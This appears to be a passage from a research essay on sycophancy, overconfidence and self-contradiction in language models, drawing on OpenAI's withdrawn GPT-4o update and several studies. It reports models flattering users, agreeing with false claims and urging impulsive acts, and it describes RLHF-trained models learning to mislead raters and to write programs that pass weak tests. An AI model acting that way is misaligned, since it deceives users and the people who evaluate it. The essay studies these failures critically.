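OpenAI did use its users' ratings as a reward, and had to undo the results within days. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, a model it offered in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fed their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts. That Sunday night, staff changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday they began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

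In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI first attributed the sycophancy to focusing too much on short-term feedback. In its longer post of 2 May, it explained that the update had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down that people give to ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believed that this and the update's other changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

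A made-up example shows how changing the weights could do this. Suppose agreeing with a false claim scores 0.5 lower than correcting it on the primary reward, but 0.8 higher on users' ratings. If the ratings have a tenth of the weight, the combined gap is −0.37 and training reduces agreement. If they have half the weight, the gap is +0.15 and training increases agreement, although neither signal has changed.

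The update also changed how the model used memory and more recent data, so the episode doesn't isolate the effect of user ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. In what it called an early assessment, OpenAI said the ratings had probably amplified the shift, since user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses".

The checks before release also relied too heavily on users' approval. The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the launch tests measured sycophancy, and OpenAI sided with the users. Approval is a poor test for sycophancy because users can like a model that flatters them. OpenAI later said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process and treat behaviour problems as grounds for holding a model back.

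### From agreement to self-contradiction

Users disagree with one another, so a model that agrees with each of them can't hold one position. Shapira and colleagues stress that the bias in raters' choices favours whichever side the user is on, not one fixed side of a debate. Agreeing can therefore earn a higher reward than disagreeing on both of two prompts that take opposite views of the same question, and collecting data from both sides won't cancel out the bias.

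Imagine that two people ask about muscle and fat in separate sessions. One believes that muscle can turn into fat, and the other believes that it can't. Before preference training, the model gets this right 70% of the time, so it agrees with the mistaken user 30% of the time and with the correct user 70% of the time. Apply the reward gap of 0.41 to both prompts. (The gap should really be larger for the correct user, since raters reward accuracy as well.)

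| Optimisation strength | Agrees with the mistaken user | Agrees with the correct user | Agrees with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 70% | 21% |
| 1 | 39% | 78% | 30% |
| 5 | 76% | 95% | 72% |

The model contradicts itself when it agrees with both users, and also when it tells both that they are wrong, which it does another 21% of the time before training. Counting both kinds, the contradiction rate is 42% before training, 44% at strength 1 and 74% at strength 5. Light training mostly replaces one kind of contradiction with the other, while heavy training makes contradictions much more common. Neither user will notice the contradictions that heavy training adds, because each is told that they were right.

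Sharma and colleagues observed this pattern in five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. They asked each assistant for feedback on an argument, a poem or a maths solution, and varied only whether the user claimed to like it. The feedback was more positive when the user claimed to like the text and more negative when the user claimed to dislike it.

Another test used 15 famous poems that each assistant had attributed to the right poet when asked directly. The researchers then requested an analysis but named the wrong poet. The assistants often went along with the mistake. One that had correctly attributed "Song" to John Donne would discuss it as Sylvia Plath's if the user did. These models are from 2023, and the rates will have changed, but the test is useful because it rules out ignorance as the cause.

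*ELEPHANT*, a benchmark from 2026, tests models on both sides of the same moral conflict. *When the market asks no price*, an article on the psychological effects of chatbots, reports its finding that models affirmed both sides in 48% of cases. A model that affirmed each side 69% of the time, regardless of what it told the other, would also affirm both about 48% of the time. Affirming both sides may be reasonable in some cases, since two people in a quarrel can each have a point.

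Information about the user can change a model's answer to the same question. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models identical messages with and without a user profile placed just before them. A profile that matched the user raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points. An earlier conversation with somebody else also raised it, so the increase did not come only from tailoring answers to the user.

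Most measurements of sycophancy don't count contradictions. When a model sided with a Reddit poster the community had condemned, Cheng and colleagues didn't ask it what it thought of such behaviour in general, so their 51% could include models with lax but consistent standards. A model can also agree with different users without contradicting itself, for example by telling two people with different tastes that each has chosen a good colour for the kitchen. It may give a user the same answer every time if the user never changes their mind, but it may abandon a correct answer within a session if the user pushes back.

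Even when a model takes both sides, the conflict can be hard to find in the text. Stanford notes that the models in the *Science* study rarely told users outright that they were right. One user asked whether he was wrong to have pretended to his girlfriend for two years that he was unemployed. The model called his behaviour unconventional and attributed it to a sincere wish to understand the relationship. If the girlfriend had asked about the same deception and received an equally sympathetic answer, a program searching for a "yes" and a "no" would have found neither.

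## Do raters reward fluent and confident answers over checked ones?

A human rater would also find it hard to check the two sympathetic replies about a feigned job loss. The rater would have to compare them, look past the kind wording and work out what each one implied, but could see within seconds that both were well written. A hurried rater may therefore reward the writing and miss the mistake, even without wanting to be flattered or agreed with.

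### What it costs to check an answer

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, argue that raters look for shortcuts. Raters can see at a glance whether an answer is fluent but not whether it is accurate, so fluency is likely to count for more. The study's pay rates show how little time raters have. It paid 60 pence for checking a pair of answers for errors and 30 pence for scoring a pair's overall quality. Median pay was over £13 an hour, so a typical rater spent less than three minutes looking for up to ten kinds of error in two answers, and less than a minute and a half on the overall scores. The instructions for the error check included looking up facts on Wikipedia or Google.

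A contradiction can take even longer to find, because the rater has to compare two statements. A 12-sentence answer contains 66 pairs of sentences, although a rater can skip most pairs because the sentences concern different things. If the two contradictory statements are in separate sessions, even a careful rater will miss the contradiction.

If raters prefer a confident tone, the reward can favor wrong answers unless raters check the facts often enough. Suppose they compare a wrong but confident answer with a right but hedged one. With probability c, the rater checks the facts and picks the right answer. Otherwise the rater goes by tone and picks the confident answer 70% of the time. The wrong answer then wins with probability 0.7 × (1 − c), which is more than half whenever c is below about 29%. If raters check one pair in ten, the wrong answer wins 63% of the time, and the Bradley-Terry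 formula gives it a reward 0.53 higher than the right answer's. If they check half the pairs, the wrong answer wins 35% of the time and its reward is 0.62 lower.

As Shapira and colleagues stress in the case of agreement, training can amplify a gap like this but doesn't create it.

### Assertive answers and overlooked errors

Hosking and colleagues first looked at what an overall score captures. One group of crowdworkers marked 900 texts, mostly written by language models, for ten kinds of error. Another group scored the same texts from 1 to 5 by whatever standards they liked. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score most. Factual errors and misreporting material in the request lowered it much less.

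Researchers had paired some texts with the wrong prompt as an attention check. Raters reported more factual errors and self-contradictions in these texts, although whether a text contradicts itself doesn't depend on the prompt. They had probably formed a poor impression of the texts, which affected how they judged some kinds of error, but not repetition, refusals or formatting. So even when researchers ask raters directly about contradictions, the answers partly reflect a general impression.

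In the main experiment, the researchers gave the models hidden instructions to answer either authoritatively and persuasively, as if they knew the topic well, or cautiously and defensively, as if they didn't. Crowdworkers again marked the errors. The researchers then marked a sample of 300 answers themselves to estimate the true error rates. The table leaves out refusals.

| Instruction | Factual errors, crowdworkers | Factual errors, researchers | Self-contradictions, crowdworkers | Self-contradictions, researchers |
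|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 0.2% | 1.7% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 2.7% | 2.1% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 0.3% | 1.8% |

Crowdworkers reported the most factual errors in the cautious answers. Those answers had the fewest, perhaps because they were shorter and made fewer claims. Crowdworkers reported errors at about one eleventh of the researchers' rate for assertive answers, but at more than half of it for cautious ones. The researchers concede that their marks aren't strictly unbiased, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a wide gap.

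Tone had no significant effect on how many contradictions the crowdworkers reported. This is weak evidence that tone doesn't matter, because there were so few contradictions. The 300 answers covered five conditions (two more instructions varied how complex the language was), or about 60 answers each, so a rate of 1.8% is a single answer.

Overall quality scores rose with assertiveness (a correlation of 0.68), and the cautious answers got the lowest scores. The evidence about training is weaker. At the same quality score, Llama 2 13B, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than a model from Cohere. Hosking and colleagues call this result preliminary because the two companies' models also differed in other ways.

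### Does training make wrong answers more convincing?

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of training directly in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They had people judge a model's answers from before and after RLHF, then compared their judgments with the known correct answers.

One task was reading comprehension. The model chose between two answers to a question about a story of about 5,000 tokens and wrote an argument for its choice. Raters had three minutes to decide which answer was right and could consult the story. The other task was programming. Raters had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could write tests and run the code. The 35 reading raters were mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and the ten programming raters were students with Python experience. All raters were paid more for correct verdicts.

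The researchers used two reward models for the reading task, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, the reward was 1 if the code passed the two easiest tests and 0 otherwise. They chose this reward because raters in a pilot study had written only 2.4 simple tests per program on average.

| Task and reward | Raters' error rate, before and after RLHF | Wrong answers that raters accepted, before and after |
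|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The share of answers that raters approved rose by 6 to 14 percentage points after the model's training, while the share of correct answers barely changed. With the first reward model, the raters' final error rate on the reading task was above 50%, which is worse than guessing.

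The programming raters could run the code, but wrong programs still misled them. They spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, 558 seconds against 540, and wrote slightly more tests. But after training, wrong programs could pass all three to five tests that a rater wrote, whereas before training they typically failed the first one. This result reflects weak tests more than a preference for fluent writing, because the reward was itself an automatic check. Shapira and colleagues argue that a bias in this kind of reward means the check was badly specified.

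Raters could also get help from critiques written by another model or from a debate between models. Wen and colleagues noted that most studies of such help had not tested it on subtle, misleading errors. To expose a contradiction with an answer from another session, a tool would also have to find that answer and show it to the rater.

The researchers describe self-contradiction in the reading task without counting cases. Before RLHF, the model's arguments for wrong answers were often inconsistent. In one, the model began by defending answer A and ended by defending answer B, and raters easily spotted the problem. After RLHF, the model tended to defend the same answer throughout. Training on approval seems to have made the model more consistent within a single answer, and so made its mistakes harder to catch.

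### The review of the code

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) found serious problems in the code for the reading task. During training, the program cut each story to 482 tokens. They had GPT-4o check the shortened stories, and it judged that about 86–88% didn't contain enough information to settle the question. The language model therefore usually couldn't work out the right answer. The reward model didn't see the story at all, so it couldn't tell whether an answer was right. When they ran the original code, each trained model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

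They then reran the version whose reward model was trained on Chatbot Arena votes. This time they gave both models the full story, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1 and made some smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed at about 50% in the original experiment.

Chandna and colleagues attribute the original pattern, in which reward rose while accuracy fell slightly, entirely to the missing information, but their own results don't quite support this. When they again left out or shortened stories but kept the newer model and the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, yet the original pattern didn't return. The change of model or one of the smaller changes must have been enough to remove it, and in either case the original result is fragile.

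The reviewers didn't repeat the human study, the version with the other reward model, or the programming experiment. In the programming experiment's code, they found that training truncated about 35% of the prompts and limited the model's output to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs.

They accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead people, and that this has happened in products trained on users' feedback. But they dispute that the experiment shows how much ordinary RLHF, which uses paid raters, produces this behaviour. They think the reported effects are probably much too large.

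According to the review, Wen's team replied that the limits were deliberate, because real evaluators also have limited information. The first author added that human judges in an earlier study hadn't seen the whole story either. The reviewers answer that those judges had other sources of information, and that the paper never mentions these limits. The reply is partly reasonable, because a reward model without the story resembles a rater who has no time to read it. But most raters can check something, and the experiment then only shows what happens when checking is impossible.

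The raters' results from before RLHF support the claim that checking is hard, however this dispute is resolved. With three minutes and access to the story, people accepted 41–47% of the wrong answers they judged. With ten minutes and the ability to run the code, they accepted 30% of the wrong programs.

### Length and confidence in current reward models

A reward model can learn the preferences of raters who ran out of time. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models. Four were recent and close to the best available, and the fifth was an older model based on DeBERTa, a smaller kind of language model.

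To test for length bias, they compared right and wrong answers of about the same length to school mathematics problems, then padded the right answers from 171 words to about 477. To test for a bias towards confidence, they put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of right answers and compared them with wrong answers stated plainly. To test for a bias towards agreeing with the user, they had the user suggest a wrong answer to a question that the reward model otherwise got right.

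| Reward model | Prefers the right answer, normal length | Prefers the right answer, padded | Accuracy lost when the right answer is hedged | Switches to the user's wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 49.5% | 83.7% | 9.4 points | 63.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 30.6 points | 43.1% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 23.1 points | 23.7% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 22.6 points | 58.3% |
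| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 27.1 points | 30.8% |

The older reward model strongly favoured long answers, but all four newer ones gave them lower scores. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for length and seem to have overcorrected. The claim that reward models favour long answers is therefore out of date, at least where a short answer is enough.

The bias towards confidence is clearer. All five reward models were less accurate when the right answer was hedged, by an average of 22.6 percentage points. Skywork-Llama-8B led a public ranking of reward models at the time, but on multiple-choice mathematics it preferred a hedged right answer to a plain wrong one only 26.5% of the time. It is reasonable to prefer a plain right answer to a hedged one, because it is more useful, but the models also usually preferred a plain wrong answer to the same wrong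 answer with a hedge. The test used short, formulaic sentences and questions with known answers, so the bias may be larger or smaller in ordinary conversation.

This bias was fairly easy to remove. Fein and colleagues compared a reward model's internal activity on hedged and plain versions of the same answers, took the average difference, and removed that component before the model calculated its score. The loss from hedging fell to less than 2 points in every model, and average accuracy on a general benchmark stayed at 70.1%. The same method failed for agreement because it couldn't reduce harmful agreement without reducing useful agreement or causing other problems. On multiple-choice mathematics, for example, it made AllenAI-Llama-8B more likely to accept users' wrong suggestions and far less likely to accept their right ones.

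Correcting one bias can also bring out another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with Skywork-Llama-8B as the reward model, and subtracted a penalty from the reward for every token in the answer. The answers became shorter, as intended, but the model also became overconfident, and its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change.

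Without the length penalty, the same training left the language model's confidence and accuracy where they had started. This doesn't fit well with the simple version of the fluency argument. The reward model, Skywork-Llama-8B, loses 27 points of accuracy when right answers are hedged, yet training on its rewards didn't by itself make the language model sound more confident. One possible reason is that the language model rarely hedged to begin with, which would leave the reward little to change. This result comes from one small model and one training set, but it shows that a bias in the reward model need not carry over to the language model.

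An AI judge, a language model that developers use to grade answers, can also process a long answer quickly, but its grades may still depend on style. The figures for reward models don't automatically apply to AI judges. Lamparth and colleagues treat human and AI labels separately because the measured reliance on features such as length depends on the labeller.

### Fluency compared with agreement

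The evidence on how confidence affects human raters is at least as good as the evidence on how agreement does. Hosking and colleagues deliberately varied the tone of answers and found that people missed more errors in assertive ones. The comparison datasets conflict on whether raters prefer answers that agree with false claims. But the tone experiment used models from 2023 and mainly measured which errors people overlooked, whereas the datasets record which answers people chose.

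Recent reward models show both biases. The last two columns of the table can't be compared directly, because the agreement test included only questions that the reward model had first got right. The bias toward agreement does look harder to fix, though.

The evidence on agreement and the evidence on fluency differ most on what happens after training. For agreement, the evidence includes an experiment in which the reward gap predicted the direction of the change, and the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew. For fluency, it consists of a preliminary comparison of models from different companies, a disputed experiment, and a training run in which confidence rose only after the researchers penalised length. It is reasonable to believe that raters and reward models favour confident answers, but there is much weaker evidence that ordinary preference training makes models confidently wrong.

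Confidence is also less directly linked to self-contradiction than agreeing with users is. A model that agrees with two users who disagree contradicts itself, but a model that always sounds confident can still give everyone the same answer. Confidence matters when the model is unsure. Suppose it dates a painting to 1911 in one session and to 1912 in another. If it says both times that it is guessing, the answers hardly conflict, but if it states both dates as fact, at least one statement is false. A reward that penalises hedging favours stating the dates as fact, which is one reason researchers have tried rewarding models for stating their confidence accurately.

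## Can a model explain a concept correctly and then misapply it?

A rater who asks a chatbot what a haiku is and gets a clear, correct definition will probably assume that the chatbot can also recognise a haiku and write one. This assumption is usually safe with people. *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) describes explaining a concept well as a good but fallible sign that a person can use it. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) tested the assumption on language models and found that it often fails.

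In one of their examples, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. It then wrote text that was supposed to follow the scheme but didn't rhyme. When the researchers asked about that text, the model seemed to recognise the mistake.

### What counts as a potemkin

The name refers to Potemkin villages, façades with nothing behind them. Mancoridis and colleagues treat a concept as a rule, f*, that classifies every relevant piece of text as valid or invalid. Each person or model applies its own version of the rule, f, which may differ from f*.

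People tend to misunderstand concepts in a few regular ways. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables, instead of 5, 7 and 5, will get every haiku wrong in the same way and will also give the wrong definition. A few well-chosen questions can therefore expose the mistake. The paper calls a minimal set of such questions a keystone. If a person's interpretation of a concept matches the correct one on the whole keystone, it matches everywhere. A model has potemkin understanding if it gets the keystone right but still gets the concept wrong somewhere else, and each such error is a potemkin.

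In the main experiment, the keystone was a correct definition. The researchers didn't test people to check that this was enough.

### From defining to using

The experiment covered 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, such as slant rhyme; 9 ideas from game theory, such as Pareto optimality; and 11 psychological biases, such as the sunk cost fallacy. Seven models from 2024 and early 2025 defined each concept, and the researchers judged 94.2% of the definitions correct. Each model then did three kinds of task with the concepts it had defined correctly: saying whether something was an example of the concept, writing an example that met certain constraints, and editing a text so that it became or stopped being an example.

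The paper doubles the error rate for classification only, so that 1 means random guessing. The table shows the undoubled rates, which are the share of answers that were wrong.

| Model | Classifying | Writing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24.5% | 23% | 29% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 23.5% | 39% | 52% |
| GPT-4o | 26.5% | 38% | 35% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27% | 41% | 43% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 28.5% | 38% | 36% |
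| Llama 3.3 70B | 28.5% | 43% | 36% |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 33% | 62% | 52% |
| All seven | 27.5% | 40% | 40% |

These averages hide large differences between subjects. Claude made no mistakes when writing or editing examples of psychological biases, while Gemini and Qwen2-VL failed every writing task in game theory. Each model wrote only one example per concept, so the figures for writing are rough.

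The paper specifies separate queries for the incoherence test described below, but not whether this experiment used them. The definitions and tasks seem to have been separate prompts here too, so a model probably couldn't look back at its own definition.

### Hard tasks, disputed labels and human lapses

Some of the writing tasks required much more than knowing the concept. In one sample prompt, the model had to write an example that involved friendship, used dialogue and included the word "gravity". For Pareto optimality, it had to produce a three-by-three table of payoffs with a specified number of Pareto-optimal outcomes, sometimes without repeating any number. A model could understand the concept and still break one of these constraints. This may be why Gemini failed all the game theory writing tasks but got only 18% of the classification questions wrong.

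*You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) raises a similar objection to a different set of language tests. In one, models must pretend that "glart" is a word for both a group of aliens and the act of pleasing. The paper questions whether a model must pass such a test to be useful for studying language. Unlike "glart", the potemkin concepts are real, though a few are obscure, such as accismus, the feigned refusal of something one wants.

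Some of the labels are also debatable. For psychological biases, three psychologists judged whether a Reddit poster showed a given bias, and their majority verdict became the correct answer. Models disagreed with these labels 31–41% of the time, compared with 9–27% in game theory, where the examples came from economics PhD students. Some of the "wrong" answers about biases may be reasonable readings of an ambiguous post.

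A single definition may also be too weak a keystone. Mancoridis and colleagues give the example of a student who can state the quadratic formula but hasn't yet applied it. They simulated a stricter keystone that also required several correct classifications, and found that models that met it were only modestly more likely to get ten further questions all right. But this is a demanding test, since a model that gets each question right 90% of the time will get all ten right only about 35% of the time.

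People might fail these tasks too. The researchers give examples of mistakes that someone who understood the concept would not make, but they chose those examples as illustrations and didn't test people on the tasks. If many people can define a concept and then misapply it, a correct definition isn't a keystone, and the models' failures aren't potemkins in the paper's sense. The failures would still matter to a user who trusted the definition.

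### Consistently wrong, or inconsistent?

A model that misapplies a concept may be following a wrong rule consistently, like a person who thinks haiku have a 5-8-5 pattern. Or it may apply one rule when writing and another when judging. The incoherence test is meant to distinguish these cases. Nine models each wrote five examples and five non-examples of every concept, then judged in a separate query whether each text was an example. The score is twice the share of texts where the judgement didn't match what the model had set out to write. A score of 0 means the two always matched, and 1 means they matched half the time, as expected by chance.

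Someone who believes haiku follow a 5-8-5 syllable pattern would score 0, because they would write 5-8-5 poems and then call them haiku. The score therefore rises when someone writes by one rule and judges by another, but not when they apply the same wrong rule to both.

The paper reports scores from 0.02 to 0.64, although the lowest overall score in its table is 0.03, for OpenAI's o3-mini. GPT-4o scored 0.64, so its judgement conflicted with its intention for 32% of the texts. Claude 3.5 scored 0.61 overall and 1.04 on game theory, which is slightly worse than chance. The other seven models all scored below 0.2.

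The researchers conclude that the failures reflect incoherence as well as misunderstanding, but this conclusion fits some models much better than others. Qwen2-VL was the worst at using concepts and had an incoherence score of only 0.13, while Claude was the best at writing examples and had one of the highest scores. Qwen2-VL may have followed wrong rules consistently. It may also have written correct examples when given no extra constraints and failed only on the harder tasks.

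A high score doesn't prove that a model has conflicting ideas of a concept either. In the rhyme example, GPT-4o's explanation and its later judgement were both right, and only its writing was wrong. A person who knows the rhyme scheme can also write a line that breaks it and notice afterwards. Checking whether the text or the judgement was wrong in each mismatch would help separate slips in writing from a confused concept.

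A second, automatic test started from exam questions that a model had answered correctly. The model wrote related questions, answered them, and then graded its answers in new prompts. It also graded copies of the answers to which it had deliberately added an error. The average score was 0.62, which means the grade differed from the expected one 31% of the time. In one case, Claude wrote a question about two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers. It correctly answered that they were third cousins, but then marked that answer wrong.

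Mancoridis and colleagues call 0.62 a lower bound because it misses cases where a model wrongly accepts its own wrong answer. It is better described as a lower bound on errors than on misunderstood concepts, because the grading prompt required all of an answer's reasoning to be correct, so a slip in arithmetic could count as a failure. The two tests also rank the models very differently, so how incoherent a model looks depends a lot on the task. Gemini scored 0.09 for incoherence and 0.86 on the automatic test, while GPT-4o scored 0.64 and 0.46.

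### Contradictions about order

When a model contradicts itself about which of two people was born first, obscure concepts or disputed labels are unlikely to be the cause. The arts test by Lin and colleagues was one of several in which models compared dates, compass directions or family relations. Each prompt asked about a single pair, so the contradictions were between answers to different prompts. An answer such as "northeast" gives two orderings, one east–west and one north–south.

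The measure covers every pair of items in both orders, so a set of 20 items requires 380 answers. Lin and colleagues divide the number of backward arrows by 190, the largest number of answers that could need reversing, so the score is about twice the share of answers that point backwards. A model that always answered "before" would contradict itself on every pair and score 100%.

The table shows the results for three of the stronger models. The fictional map and the family tree came with enough facts to answer every question, so those two columns simply show error rates. The map columns cover only east–west order.

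| Model | Births, older figures | Births, recent figures | US states | Fictional map | Family tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13.7% | 1.1% | 0.9% | 72.7% | 13.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 9.5% | 1.1% | 0.4% | 26.7% | 9.8% |
| o4-mini | 14.7% | 3.7% | 0.7% | 0.0% | 2.0% |

The models contradicted themselves much more about figures such as the Norman writer Wace than about those such as Steve Jobs, probably because they were less sure of the older dates. The prompt for this version of the fictional map gave each place's position only relative to the one before, so the model had to add up the steps. The two reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, did this much better than GPT-4o.

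Lin and colleagues traced some contradictions to a model giving the same event different dates in different answers. Others arose when a model swapped A and B in its reasoning without reversing the conclusion, or compared negative longitudes backwards. These errors look more like slips than misunderstandings of what "before" or "west" means.

Some models also struggled to notice contradictions within a single prompt. When given conflicting directions and invited to point out the conflict, o4-mini did so 99% of the time, DeepSeek-R1 58% and GPT-4o 15%.

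The researchers tried two ways of repairing the answers without changing the model. One reverses the backward arrows until all the items fit a single order. The other gives each item a position x on a line and moves the positions to reduce the total cost. Each answer that i comes before j costs

max(0, 1 + xᵢ − xⱼ)

which is zero once i lies at least one unit before j. Both methods produce an order without contradictions, but it is close to the truth only if most of the original answers were right. The map rebuilt from GPT-4o's answers resembled the United States, while the one from Qwen2-7B's was close to random. When Lin and colleagues deliberately reversed a few true relations, the second method recovered almost all of them.

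Teaching two small models the facts didn't make them more consistent. After fine-tuning, Llama-3-8B's accuracy on the dates of artworks rose from 15% to 80%, but its inconsistency score on that set fell by only 1.2 points, to 15%. Qwen2-7B learned much less, and its inconsistency rose on all five sets. The paper reports that inconsistency generally increased, but Llama's scores hardly changed.

Probabilities can conflict in the same way. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) gives examples from separate chats with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model gave a 60% chance that Russia would control at least 70% of Donbas at the end of October 2026, and an 80% chance that it would control at least 75%. The second outcome includes the first, so it can't be more likely. Someone who traded £1 bets at these prices could buy the 75% bet for 80p, sell the 70% bet for 60p and lose at least 20p whatever happened. The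 model was on a low reasoning setting, and the examples don't show how often this happens.

### Writing an answer and judging it

The incoherence test is one way to measure the generator-evaluator gap. Li, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023) measured it earlier in *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs*. They cite a ChatGPT model that correctly gave 7 + 8 as 15, then called "7+8=15" false. To stop a model from scoring well by approving everything, they had it write both a right and a wrong answer, or shuffled the options it had to choose between. The model judged the answer in a separate query that quoted it. GPT-4 was consistent 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It reached 95% on trivia but only 62% on a puzzle about changing one number in an equation to reach a given total.

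A puzzle like this is harder to solve than to check. *The Future of Facts* (2026) points out that the same is true of many computational problems, and that people find it easier to recognise a name than to recall it. A model that judges an answer may only need to choose between "true" and "false", while a model that writes one has to get a whole sequence of words right. A model will therefore probably be better at judging answers than at writing them, even if its idea of a correct answer never changes.

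Tests of newer models still find a gap between judging language and writing it. In *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?*, Sieker and Zarrieß (2026) compared how well 14 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote and judged language that fitted its context. Many were more accurate as judges. The difference was especially large for questions with a false assumption, such as one about the age of the current king of France, but only three older models took that test. The judging prompt also stated the false assumption, while a model answering the question had to notice it. On the other tasks, the models filled in a missing word or judged a completed sentence. The study scored both writing and judging against correct answers and didn't count how often a model rejected its own work.

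Sieker and Zarrieß also note a similar gap in people, citing a study of more than 100,000 children which found that children generally understand language before they can produce it. This weakens the idea that the gap is unique to language models, though a child who can't yet form a sentence isn't quite like a model that writes a fluent but wrong one.

*The Grounding Gap* (2026) reports a related pattern in a study that included Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. Models could rate words for qualities such as sensation and emotion when asked, but when describing concepts freely, they didn't draw on these qualities the way people do. The study compared models with people, so it doesn't show that the models contradicted themselves.

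Part of the measured gap may only reflect how common a phrase is. *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* gives the example of "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction". A judge should accept both, but a writer will normally choose the first. The paper corrects for this by also measuring how likely the model is to give an answer when asked for a wrong one. If V is the probability that it accepts an answer as a judge, G the probability that it writes the answer when asked for a right one, and W the probability when asked for a wrong one, then for a consistent model

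V / (1 − V) ≈ G / W

This assumes that a phrase's popularity affects G and W equally. Suppose that when a model is asked for a noble gas, it names helium 30% of the time and oganesson 0.3% of the time. When it is asked for something that isn't a noble gas, it names them 1% and 0.01% of the time. G / W is 30 for both, so as a judge the model should accept each about 97% of the time, even though it almost never writes "oganesson".

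The paper then measures the correlation between the writing and judging scores, where 1 is perfect and 0 means no linear relationship. On an instruction-following task, a similar correction raised the correlation for Google's Gemma-2-9B from 0.16 to 0.44. Among models from 2026, Qwen-3.5-9B had corrected correlations of 0.22 for following instructions, 0.30 for coding and 0.43 for naming members of a category. Gemma-4-31B's correlation for coding was 0.34 before correction and either 0.22 or 0.39 after it, depending on the method.

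These low figures don't mean that the models usually reject their own answers, because the candidate answers came from a fixed set and many were ones that the model would rarely write. For the coding task, the researchers put the variable names of correct programs in capitals so that the model would be less likely to write those programs.

A small gap between a model's writing and its judging doesn't prove understanding, because the model may make the same mistake in both. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models judged wrong answers to questions about medical images. They judged in a fresh context, without knowing which model had written each answer. The odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the judge had written it. At those odds, a model that accepted 30% of other models' wrong answers would accept 50% to 79% of comparable wrong answers of its own.

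## Do models keep to the rules and positions they state?

A model's statements about its own conduct are harder to check than a haiku it writes, which can be judged on its own. If a chatbot says it is cautious, or that it would never recommend shares for money needed within a year, a researcher has to compare the claim with what it does when a case comes up. Psychologists have long had this problem with people, and some researchers have used their methods to study language models.

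### Questionnaires and behaviour

In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave two standard questionnaires to 12 models, from small open ones to GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. One covers the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism), and the other covers self-regulation, roughly self-control in pursuit of a goal.

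The models then did tasks adapted from psychology experiments. In a card game that measures risk-taking, they were told that some of the 32 cards would lose them points, and they chose how many to turn over. A word-association test measured social bias. To measure honesty, the researchers asked factual questions and had the models state their confidence twice, once when answering and once on review. To measure sycophancy, they gave each model a moral dilemma, then the same dilemma preceded by a user's opposing opinion.

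Psychologists have found, for example, that agreeable people tend to conform more and that people with good self-regulation tend to take fewer risks. Han and colleagues looked for the same links between traits and behaviour in the models. Only about 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant, and 52% of those ran in the direction found in people, where chance would give 50%. When all links were counted, significant or not, the larger models did somewhat better, with 64% in the human direction for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 68% for GPT-4o and 82% for Qwen3-235B, but only the Qwen result was clearly above chance.

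The researchers also told the models to adopt an agreeable personality, then used a statistical formula to predict from a model's scores whether it had received this instruction. The models described themselves on the questionnaire as much more agreeable but gave in to users about as often as before. A rise of one standard deviation in self-reported agreeableness multiplied the odds that a model had received the instruction by about 52 (a coefficient of 3.95). The same rise in the sycophancy score multiplied those odds by only 1.03, and by no more than about 1.4 for any of the three versions of the instruction.

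This is good evidence that a questionnaire is a poor guide to what a model will do. It is weaker evidence of self-contradiction, because a model can consistently call itself considerate and keep its moral views when someone disagrees. Agreeableness and conformity tend to go together in people, but a model can have one without the other and not contradict itself. The analysis also compared repeated runs of the same model, so if a model described itself in nearly the same way every time, there would be little variation to correlate with anything else.

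### Stated values and chosen actions

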